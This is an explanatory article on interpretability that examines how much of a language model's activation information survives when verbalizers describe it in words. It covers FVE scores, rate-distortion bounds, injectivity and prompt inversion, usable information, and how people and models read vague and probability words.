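# How much numerical information survives when a model's activations are described in words

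## Activations, descriptions and three meanings of "preserved"

A large language model predicts text by computing on vectors, which are lists of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors it computes between input and output are called activations, and they hold information about the text. People can't read activations directly, so several research groups have built methods that translate them into ordinary sentences, and some have also built methods that turn sentences back into activations. How much of the numerical information survives depends on the method. It also depends on what "survives" means, because a description can be good enough to rebuild a vector and still make false claims about it.

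### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns each vector into a score for every token that could come next.

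Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers communicate through. Anything a later layer takes from an earlier one has to be in the sum, so it is a good place to look for what a model has computed.

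The word "activation" can refer to other internal vectors, but the methods that put activations into words mostly work on the residual stream of the model being described (the target model) at one layer and one token position. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model of 50 layers gives 50,000 such vectors. Attention lets each vector carry information about everything earlier in the text, but no vector can depend on later words. In the unfinished sentence "Marie dropped the vase and it", the vector at "it" starts as that word's entry in the embedding table. Some layers later, it may also encode that "it" refers to the vase, that the vase has just fallen, and that a verb like "broke" is likely to come next. The purpose of describing the vector is to capture this added information.

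### Why a single coordinate seldom has a meaning

Nothing in the design of a transformer ties a meaning to a particular coordinate, so one should not expect the 512th number in the list to stand for, say, the language of the text. Elhage and colleagues explain that each layer takes its input from the residual stream through its own matrix and adds its output back through another. If one rotated all the vectors in the stream and adjusted the matrices to match, every coordinate would change but the model would behave exactly the same.

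Meaning attaches instead to directions, which are patterns across many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) estimate that in a vector of d numbers, a property should contribute on average about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. With 4,096 numbers, that is one part in 64. They also discuss an exception: in large transformers, a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if all coordinates are alike. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a model's weights in training, which treats each coordinate separately. A coordinate that stands out in this way does not necessarily have a meaning that anyone could put into words.

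*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" roughly for a property of the input that a network keeps track of, and calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. The activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at a time. Describing an activation in words therefore means picking out individual contributions to the sum, and a faint contribution may be hard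 to tell from interference.

### Measuring, reading and changing a vector

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Its direction is the vector divided by its norm. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Cosine similarity compares two directions by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.96. That of (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1, although the second vector is twice as long, because cosine similarity does not depend on norm.

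A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that estimates one property. Someone has to choose the property in advance and collect examples with known answers. For a yes-or-no property, *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering models, describes the usual method, which converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 and fits the weights to separate positive examples from negative ones. For a quantity such as a year or a price, the sum itself can be the estimate.

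A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It learns a long list of directions, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activation has dimensions according to Zhang and colleagues, and approximates each activation as

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + … + b

where b is a fixed vector. Training penalises the squared error of the approximation and also the total size of the weights a, so that nearly all the weights are zero for any given activation. Each direction f is a sparse autoencoder feature, and its weight a gives the feature's strength at that point in the text. The features come without names. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a person or a second model has to supply the names afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and noting what they have in common. Here too, then, the words come from a separate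 step that can go wrong separately.

Probes and sparse autoencoders leave the target model as it is. A steering vector changes it: *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) defines one as a small offset that researchers add to a model's internal representations to adjust its behaviour. One common way to get such an offset is subtraction. The researcher takes activations from a prompt with some property, subtracts those from a matched prompt without it, and keeps the difference Δ. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add it in the form

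h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖h‖ is the norm of h. Only the direction of Δ matters here, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.1, the shift is a tenth as long as the activation itself.

### Two directions of translation and one score

A verbalizer is a model that receives an activation and writes text about it. Some verbalizers write a free description, while others, known as activation oracles, answer a researcher's question. A reconstructor receives only the text and outputs a predicted activation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the two together as a round trip from activation to text to rebuilt activation in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers. A natural language autoencoder is a verbalizer and a reconstructor trained jointly to make this round trip accurate.

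The usual score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Write h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and h̄ for the mean of all activations in the test set. Then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The numerator is the mean squared error of the reconstructions. The denominator is the variance of the activations, which is also the error of a reconstructor that always returns the mean. If the mean squared error is 3 and the variance is 10, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Exact reconstruction scores 1, always returning the mean scores 0, and a reconstructor that does worse than the mean gets a negative score.

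FVE weights each property by how much it moves the vector, so a score of 0.7 does not imply that seven in ten facts survived. If the total variance is 10 and a property contributes 0.1, a translation that loses that property completely lowers FVE by only 0.01. The drop is the same whether the property is trivial or one that a safety auditor was looking for.

The score may ignore norm altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to norm 1. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that comparing two vectors of norm 1 amounts to measuring their cosine similarity, so the procedure discards length. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so an average similarity of 0.9 means a mean squared error of 0.2. Judging that result requires knowing how similar the activations were to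 begin with. If they are spread out enough to have a variance of 0.8, the FVE is 0.75. If they all point in roughly the same direction and have a variance of 0.2, the FVE is 0, and predicting the mean activation every time would give the same error.

### Three tests of a description

"The description preserves the activation" can mean that a reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the text. It can mean that a reader can learn a particular property from the text, such as the language of the prompt or the size of a number in it. Or it can mean that the statements in the text are true.

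A toy example shows how these meanings differ. A model's activations have only two numbers, and it reads four weather reports, none of which names a country. The activation is (3, 1) for the hot and windy report, (3, −1) for hot and calm, (−3, 1) for cold and windy, and (−3, −1) for cold and calm. The mean is (0, 0) and each vector's squared distance from it is 9 + 1 = 10, so the variance is 10. The example compares four ways of describing the reports, assuming that the reconstructor makes the best possible use of whatever text it gets.

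| Descriptions | Squared error | FVE | Can a reader tell the wind? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A hot day" or "a cold day" | 1 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| "A windy day" or "a calm day" | 9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "A gale in Egypt", "still air in Egypt", "a gale in Norway" or "still air in Norway" | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| "The model is processing a weather report" | 10 | 0 | No | Yes |

"A hot day" rebuilds the vector well and loses the wind entirely. "A windy day" conveys the wind perfectly and hardly helps to rebuild the vector. The descriptions with countries in them give a perfect score and are false, since no report mentions Egypt or Norway. The reconstructor has simply learned that "Egypt" goes with a first coordinate of 3, and for rebuilding that is all it needs. (Giving temperature and wind a coordinate each only keeps the sums short. Rotating all four vectors by the same angle would change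 none of the distances and so none of the scores.)

The last row shows why truth alone is a weak requirement. Denamganaï observes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a verbalizer that only had to avoid falsehood could succeed without writing anything of substance. He also distinguishes three kinds of statement. Some are about the input, such as "the report mentions a gale", and anyone can check these against the text. Others are about the activation, such as "this vector encodes strong wind", or about the whole process, such as "the model is about to advise staying indoors". Most of what people hope to learn from these descriptions is of the last kind, and there is no transcript to check it against. A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false of the activation or of the text behind it.

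The reading test needs a comparison with the vector itself, because if a reader cannot find the wind in the description, the activation may never have contained it. In the toy case, a linear probe with weights 0 and 1 returns the second coordinate, which is the wind, so "a hot day" left out information that the vector contained. With a real model, a successful probe likewise shows that the activation contained the information. An unsuccessful probe is harder to interpret, because the activation may contain the property in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

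Rebuilding has a similar ambiguity, since error can arise when the verbalizer puts an activation into words or when the reconstructor turns the words back into an activation. "A hot day" covers both (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the best any reconstructor can do is return their average, (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. If a poorer reconstructor returns (2, 0) for "a hot day" and (−2, 0) for "a cold day", the squared error rises to 2 and the FVE falls to 0.8. Half of that error comes from the verbalizer, which left out the wind, and half from the reconstructor, which put the temperature in the wrong place. In general, the mean squared error equals the variance among activations that share a description, plus the squared distance between their average and what the reconstructor returns. Real descriptions run to paragraphs, and hardly any two activations share one, so researchers can't compute the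 two parts directly. They see only the sum, and a low FVE may mean that the words left something out or that the reconstructor failed to use what was in them.

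## How much a vector can hold and how much a text can carry

A description may fail to capture an activation because a few paragraphs can't hold thousands of numbers. Information theory measures capacity in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit if both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

Computers often store each number of an activation in 16 bits, so a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. If a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, and a text of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,600 bits. By this count, the vector can hold more than seven times as many bits as the text.

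Both figures are upper limits, and neither the text nor the vector comes close to its limit. A text carries 17.2 bits per token only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position, which makes it gibberish. In ordinary prose, earlier words make later ones much easier to predict, so each token carries less information. Figures in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) work out to about 3 bits per token for passages from books when the language model Llama-3.1-8B predicts the tokens. At that rate, 500 tokens of prose carry about 1,500 bits.

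The vector's maximum capacity is just as misleading. A language model is a fixed function, so the same text always produces the same activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The activation at the end of a 1,000-token passage therefore can't hold more information than the passage, which is around 3,000 bits for prose. Anyone who has the passage and the model can compute the vector's other 62,000 bits.

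### Mutual information

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X. The mutual information between X and Y is the part of this uncertainty that Y removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If the four weather reports in the toy example above are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. "A hot day" narrows four reports down to two, so it provides 1 bit. "A windy day" also provides 1 bit, although the first description scored an FVE of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The descriptions with invented countries provide the full 2 bits. Mutual information depends only on how well the description tells the cases apart, and not on how far they lie from one another or on whether the description is true.

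A verbalizer stands at the end of a chain that runs from the source text to the activation to the description. The data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about the start of it:

I(source; description) ≤ I(source; activation)

A verbalizer can add general knowledge. If an activation encodes "Paris", the description may mention the capital of France, but this doesn't narrow down the source any further. The verbalizer can also invent details without violating the inequality. The inequality holds only if the verbalizer receives nothing except the activation. A researcher who asks "Why is the user lying about her age?" has given the verbalizer information about the source, and the answer may draw on the question.

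The inequality also applies to reconstruction, so a vector rebuilt from the description can't contain more information about the original activation than the description does. If reconstructing the activation to a given accuracy requires a certain number of bits, the description must contain at least that many.

### How many bits a given FVE requires

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that calculates this number. It gives the smallest number of bits with which any method at all, however clever, can keep the average error below a chosen level. For a quantity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, variance σ² and a permitted mean squared error D, the lecture slides by Flierl, in *Rate Distortion Theory*, give the minimum as ½ log₂(σ²/D). D/σ² is 1 − FVE, so

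bits per dimension = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

Reaching a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 takes ½ log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.87 bits per dimension, so a vector with 4,096 independent dimensions of equal variance needs about 3,560 bits.

| FVE | Bits per dimension | Bits for 4,096 equal dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 1,510 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 3,560 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 4,760 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 6,800 |
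| 0.95 | 2.16 | 8,850 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 13,610 |

If activations were like this, 500 tokens of ordinary prose could reach an FVE of at most about 0.4, and 500 tokens of the densest gibberish could reach just under 0.95. A real verbalizer would do worse because it picks its words partly at random, and a random choice between two synonyms carries no information about the vector. Yet the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8 with fewer than 500 tokens, so real activations must be easier to describe than those assumed in the table.

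Flierl notes that a Gaussian is the worst case for a given variance, since any other distribution needs fewer bits for the same error. Equal variances are also the worst case for a given total variance, and unequal ones can greatly change what the description leaves out.

Two independent Gaussian directions with variances 9 and 1, like temperature and wind in the toy example, have a total variance of 10, so an FVE of 0.7 allows an error of 3. The code that needs the fewest bits omits the second direction, which adds 1 to the error, and describes the first just well enough to reduce its error from 9 to 2. That takes ½ log₂(9/2) ≈ 1.1 bits. Two directions with variance 5 each would need 1.7 bits for the same FVE. The best possible code omits the second direction at every FVE up to 0.8, where the error in the first has fallen to 1, the variance of the second.

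The same thing can happen in an activation of realistic size. Suppose a tenth of the 4,096 directions share 90% of the variance equally, and the other nine tenths share the rest. An FVE of 0.7 then takes about 445 bits instead of 3,560, and a paragraph or two of prose can carry that many. The code that achieves this leaves out 3,686 directions. If the last digit of a price or the name of a minor character sits in those directions, the description loses it and still reaches an FVE of 0.7. Training on squared error pushes a verbalizer towards leaving out low-variance directions.

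### A text that loses nothing

A text can capture an activation exactly if it is the input that produced the activation. A reconstructor that has the target model can run it on that input, read the vector at the right layer and position, and score an FVE of 1. Whether a verbalizer could produce that text from the activation depends on whether two different inputs can lead to the same vector.

Many parts of a transformer map different vectors to the same result. Normalisation, for instance, rescales its input and so discards some of the differences between vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) treats language models as non-invertible if the input can be any list of vectors, but as invertible if it has to be a sequence of real tokens. Real token sequences are finite in number and scattered across a huge space, so different sequences can easily produce different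 results.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last token. For any two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between these vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the building blocks of a transformer are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts first differ at an earlier token, for example, an attention head can copy that token's identity into the last vector. Since models start from random parameters, they start outside the zero set with probability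 one, and gradient descent provably doesn't move them into it.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They counted two vectors as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.62 at the end. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary and compared the results, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

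They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It works from left to right:

1. For the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed vector.
2. With the first token known, it tries candidates for the second position in the same way.
3. It continues until it has the whole prompt, using gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

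On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

This is of limited help to a verbalizer, because SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of a layer and the verbalizers discussed here typically get one. Nikolaou and colleagues state that the last vector alone suffices in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. The proof also guarantees only that the vectors of two different prompts differ, not that they differ by much. SIPIT tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the two nearest candidates. A reconstruction with an FVE of 0.7 is off by nearly 40% of the typical distance between two random activations (√(0.3/2), using root-mean-square distances). The activations of prompts that differ by a single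 digit can be much closer together than that, so the original activation may identify its prompt exactly while the reconstruction fits many prompts.

Length also limits what a description can carry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their descriptions stay under 500 tokens while the training contexts are longer, so a verbalizer can't copy out the whole input. A compressed copy could still fit, because 500 tokens can hold 8,600 bits, which is enough for more than 2,500 tokens of prose at 3 bits per token. The copy would look like random tokens, and a person could learn nothing from it without the decoder.

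### Packing long texts into one vector

Injectivity concerns whether different inputs produce different vectors. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They placed a single trainable vector in a language model's input, where a token's vector would normally go, and kept the model fixed. For each text, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model, given that vector, predicted the text token by token. They counted a text length as recoverable if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

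With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of text from old books. The limit was 512 tokens for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M, an older and much smaller model. Because the books may have been in the training data, Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with fan fiction published online after October 2024. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B was again 1,568 tokens. For random sequences of words, it dropped to 792.

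They explain the difference by how predictable the texts are. A model can guess many words of a novel by itself, so the vector only has to supply the rest. To measure the vector's contribution, they calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the text it removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,870 bits for the books, 4,770 for the fan fiction and 4,540 for the random words. The limit is therefore on the number of bits, which determines how many tokens fit. This model's input vectors have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so 4,870 bits is about 7% of the nominal capacity of 65,536 bits.

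Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector for one text and one model, and the model might never produce such a vector when it processes text normally. Their experiment shows that a vector can hold a long text in a form the model can use, but not that the activation at the end of a long text holds it in that form. An ordinary activation also has to be useful for predicting the next token.

Earlier work started from vectors that a model produced in the ordinary way. Embedding models turn a passage into one vector, and search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to recover passages from their vectors. They trained a model to guess the text from its embedding, computed the embedding of the guess, and trained a second model to correct the guess using the difference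 between the two embeddings. They could repeat the correction any number of times.

When 32-token passages were reconstructed from their embeddings by a model called GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right, although its embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target. After 50 rounds of correction, with a search over several candidates in each round, 92% of the passages were exactly right. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 the figure was 61%, and it fell to 8% when the passages averaged 81 tokens. The embeddings of those mostly inexact reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so two texts can evidently differ in wording and have almost the same vector.

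Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings reduced search quality by only 2%, while the overlap between recovered and original wording dropped to 13% of its former level. The noise hides the small differences that exact wording makes to a vector, but not the large differences that topic makes.

### Usable information

If every last-token activation identifies its prompt, then it also determines every property of that prompt, from its language to the position of each comma. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find a property, the information is not missing. This is correct for mutual information, but it also makes mutual information a poor guide to what anyone can learn from an activation. The measure is at its maximum for every property, so it can't distinguish one that a simple probe can read from one that would take years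 of computing to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes the reader into account. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In terms of mutual information the messages reveal the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. To anyone who can't break it, they reveal nothing. To capture this, one first chooses a family V of predictors, meaning the methods that the reader is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is then

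I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it is given X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, the difference is the information a linear probe can extract from a vector. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a vector can contain a lot of information about a property even when a linear predictor can extract very little of it.

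In the toy example, suppose a hot day is bearable if it is windy and a cold day is bearable if it is calm. The bearable reports then have the activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the unbearable ones have (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The vector fully determines whether the day is bearable, so it holds 1 bit about that. But no weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the bearable reports from the unbearable ones, and the best a linear probe can do is answer "50%" every time, so the information it can use is 0 bits.

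Suppose a verbalizer multiplies the two coordinates and writes "bearable" if the product is positive and "unbearable" if it is negative. The text carries 1 bit, compared with the vector's 2, and nobody can reconstruct the temperature or the wind from it, so its FVE is 0. But the text's 1 bit tells a reader whether the day was bearable, while a linear probe gets no information about that from the vector.

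Xu and colleagues stress that the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, lets a person learn much more from it, even though it adds no information in principle. A description of an activation helps in a similar way. Someone who looks at 4,096 raw numbers can use practically none of the information in them, so even a short and very lossy text may leave that person far better informed.

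FVE fits into the same scheme. Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance if the predictors are linear and surprise is measured with a Gaussian of fixed width. The same algebra works with a neural network in place of the linear function. An FVE score for a description therefore measures the information that the reconstructor can use to guess the vector with a small squared error. A person who reads the same description for another purpose may get much more or much less out of it.

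Usable information has a drawback when the aim is to find out what the target model was doing, because the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. In the toy example, the verbalizer did the multiplication. Nothing in the activation shows that the target model ever worked out whether the day was bearable, and a reader who sees only the word "bearable" can't tell which model drew that conclusion.

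## Replacing a value with a word: vague terms and neuron descriptions

Descriptions of activations rarely contain numbers. If a model uses the value 0.83 to represent how angry a message sounds, the description will probably be "very angry", which would also fit 0.79 or 0.9. Such a phrase acts as a quantizer, a rule that replaces every value in a range with a single symbol.

### Five words for one number

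Suppose a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A writer names it with five words that each cover a fifth of the range: "barely" up to 0.2, "slightly" up to 0.4, then "moderately", "strongly" and "extremely". All five words are equally frequent, so each carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A reader who knows the scheme guesses the midpoint of the range, so "strongly" becomes 0.7. For a range of width w the mean squared error of this guess is w²/12, which here is 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.0033. The variance of the original value is 1/12 ≈ 0.083, so

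FVE = 1 − 0.0033/0.083 = 0.96

If a quantity is uniformly distributed and k words divide its range into equal intervals, the words preserve a fraction 1 − 1/k² of its variance. Two words preserve 0.75 and ten preserve 0.99, so a small vocabulary can preserve nearly all the variance of one quantity.

This works only if the writer and the reader agree on the ranges. If the reader places every word 0.1 too high, for example taking "strongly" to mean 0.8 instead of 0.7, the mean squared error grows by 0.1² = 0.01 and FVE falls to 0.84. The words still carry 2.3 bits, because they separate the same five ranges. A reader who knew about the shift could subtract it and bring FVE back to 0.96.

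Describing all 4,096 coordinates of an activation this way would take 4,096 × 2.32 ≈ 9,500 bits. By the previous section's estimates, 500 tokens carry about 1,500 bits as ordinary prose and at most 8,600 as gibberish, so a description of that length can cover only some of the coordinates. If the writer is free to choose which ones, the description must also identify them, which takes up to 12 more bits per coordinate (log₂ 4,096). At that rate, 500 tokens of prose can describe about a hundred coordinates individually.

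Single coordinates seldom mean anything, so a useful description names features instead, and there are more features than coordinates. Picking one feature from 262,000, the size of a sparse autoencoder discussed below, takes 18 bits. Adding one of five adverbs for its strength takes only another 2.3 bits, so lack of space can't be the main reason a description mentions anger but not how strong it is.

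### Coarse words and vague words

The five words in the example are coarse, but each has exact boundaries, unlike the ordinary word "strongly". Lipman (2025) stresses this difference in the economics paper *Why is Language Vague?*. "Taller than six feet" is less informative than "six foot two", but it still picks out a definite set of people, whereas "tall" is vague because it doesn't.

A vague word can be modelled as a partly random choice. In the five-word scheme, the writer could toss a coin between the two neighbouring words whenever the value lies within 0.05 of a border. With four borders, this affects 40% of all values. Each toss loses one bit of information, so the average falls from 2.3 bits to 1.9. FVE falls only from 0.96 to 0.94 if the reader knows about the coin and adjusts the guesses. Blurred borders do much less damage here than a reader with a shifted scale.

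Vague terms still do some harm, and Lipman asks why every known language has them. In his model, a speaker observes something, such as a person's height, and sends one of a limited number of messages. A listener hears the message and acts, and both receive the same payoff. A precise language is a fixed rule that assigns one message to each observation, and a vague language is a random mixture of such rules. The mixture's payoff is the average of its rules' payoffs, so at least one of those rules does as well as the mixture. In this model, a vague language therefore never does better than the best precise one, however few messages are available.

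In Lipman's example, a speaker describes a passenger to someone who will meet him at the airport. They have two words, and the listener can only see who is taller than whom. The best rule is to use one word for heights above the median and the other for heights below it. The listener then approaches the tallest or the shortest person. With two other people present and all heights equally likely, this succeeds 58% of the time. Lipman also finds an equilibrium in which one word means medium height and the listener responds to the other by choosing at random between the tallest and the shortest person. That succeeds 43% of the time.

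Lipman considers the obvious defences of vague words and finds that they don't justify vagueness within the model. If the speaker can't measure height exactly, the best language draws exact borders between the speaker's states of belief. If "tall" has to suit both newborns and basketball players, it can have one exact border for each. Lipman takes the universal use of vague words as evidence that the model is missing something, not as a reason to abolish them, and suspects that people have a vague view of the world to begin with.

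Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply that Lipman's definition does not capture vagueness. Under his definition, a mathematician who alternates at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x" would count as vague, although both expressions are exact. They locate vagueness in the meaning of the word. "Around 40" means "between 40 − t and 40 + t" for some t that the speaker leaves open, and the listener has to reason about t and the quantity together.

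In their example, a speaker is estimating attendance at an event, in multiples of ten from 0 to 80. She rules out 0 and 80, gives 40 a probability of 0.64, 30 and 50 a probability of 0.16 each, and the remaining values 0.01 each. "Between 10 and 70" is the narrowest range that includes every value she considers possible, but it leads the listener to give all seven values the same probability. "Around 40" leads the listener to give 40 a probability of 0.20 and values further away lower probabilities, because values closer to 40 fall within more of the ranges the phrase could mean. Égré and Spector measure the gap between the speaker's and the listener's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. The gap is smaller for "around 40", at 0.65 nats (0.94 bits), than for "between 10 and 70", at 0.89 nats (1.28 bits).

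The two results are compatible because the speaker in this example always uses the same words for the same belief, which makes her language precise in Lipman's terms. Lipman adds in a postscript that the advantage of "around" depends on excluding messages that state the probabilities directly. Égré and Spector exclude these messages because they are cumbersome, which amounts to saying that being precise takes extra effort.

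Research on colour names makes such a cost explicit. In 2018, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues published *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*, which treats naming as an information bottleneck. A speaker has a mental representation M of a colour and chooses a word W, from which a listener tries to recover the colour U. An efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits the words carry about the speaker's representation. The second is its accuracy, weighted by β. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the optimal vocabularies with survey data on colour naming in more than a hundred languages. The real vocabularies came close to the theoretical limit, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages. The optimal vocabularies also had soft borders, like the real ones. Choosing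 at random between "blue" and "green" near the border lowers complexity, which can outweigh the loss of accuracy. Lipman's proof doesn't apply, because the complexity of a mixture of rules isn't the average of their complexities.

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained for an accurate round trip are much like Lipman's speaker and listener. They are trained toward the same goal and can use any code that works, so choosing adverbs at random only adds error unless something else in the training rewards it. A person who reads the same description did not help develop the code and may attach different values to the words.

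### What people and models mean by "likely"

Probability words are a good test of how closely readers agree on what a vague term means, because they refer to a scale that everyone knows. They also appear in descriptions of activations, where training for factual accuracy can make a verbalizer hedge.

In *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, Budescu and Wallsten (1995) review many experiments on how people understand words for probability. They represent a phrase by a membership function, which gives each probability a value from 0 (the phrase doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). A sharp term would have only the values 0 and 1. To measure the function, experimenters showed people a phrase and two spinners with different chances of winning, and asked which spinner the phrase described better and by how much. People gave consistent answers when they repeated the task. Most of the resulting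 curves had a single peak and covered a wide range of probabilities, and only a few terms, such as "toss-up", were nearly sharp.

Each curve comes from one person, so the words are vague even for individuals. A group average couldn't show this, because it would also look blurred if everyone had an exact border for "likely" but placed it somewhere different. The two problems need different solutions, because learning a particular writer's borders removes disagreement between people but not that writer's own vagueness.

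In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) compared 94 people with ten language models. The participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated the probability from Maria's point of view. Individual people's average estimates differed from the group's by 8.9 percentage points, while GPT-4's differed by 4.6. Seven of the ten models matched the group's typical answers better than individual people did.

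The models did worse when they had information about whether the statement was true. On average, the six best models gave the same expressions estimates 7 points lower with false statements than with true ones, and for "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. When a model reads a description, its estimate of a word's strength may therefore depend partly on the information it already has about the subject.

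Newer models still give some probability words different numbers than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, to put numbers on eleven probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than those in a summary of 20 human studies. The models' average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not remove the shift. When a model with this shift writes "unlikely", a person will tend to read a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

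Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number from 0 to 100 into a word or short phrase and then, in a separate query, to turn the phrase back into a number. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. If a model divided the scale into k equal ranges, used one word for each, and always converted the word back to the middle of its range, the average error would be a quarter of the range's width, or 25/k. Dividing 25 by a model's actual average error therefore gives the number of perfectly used words that would produce the same error.

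| Model | Different numbers recovered | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Equivalent number of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 0.9 |

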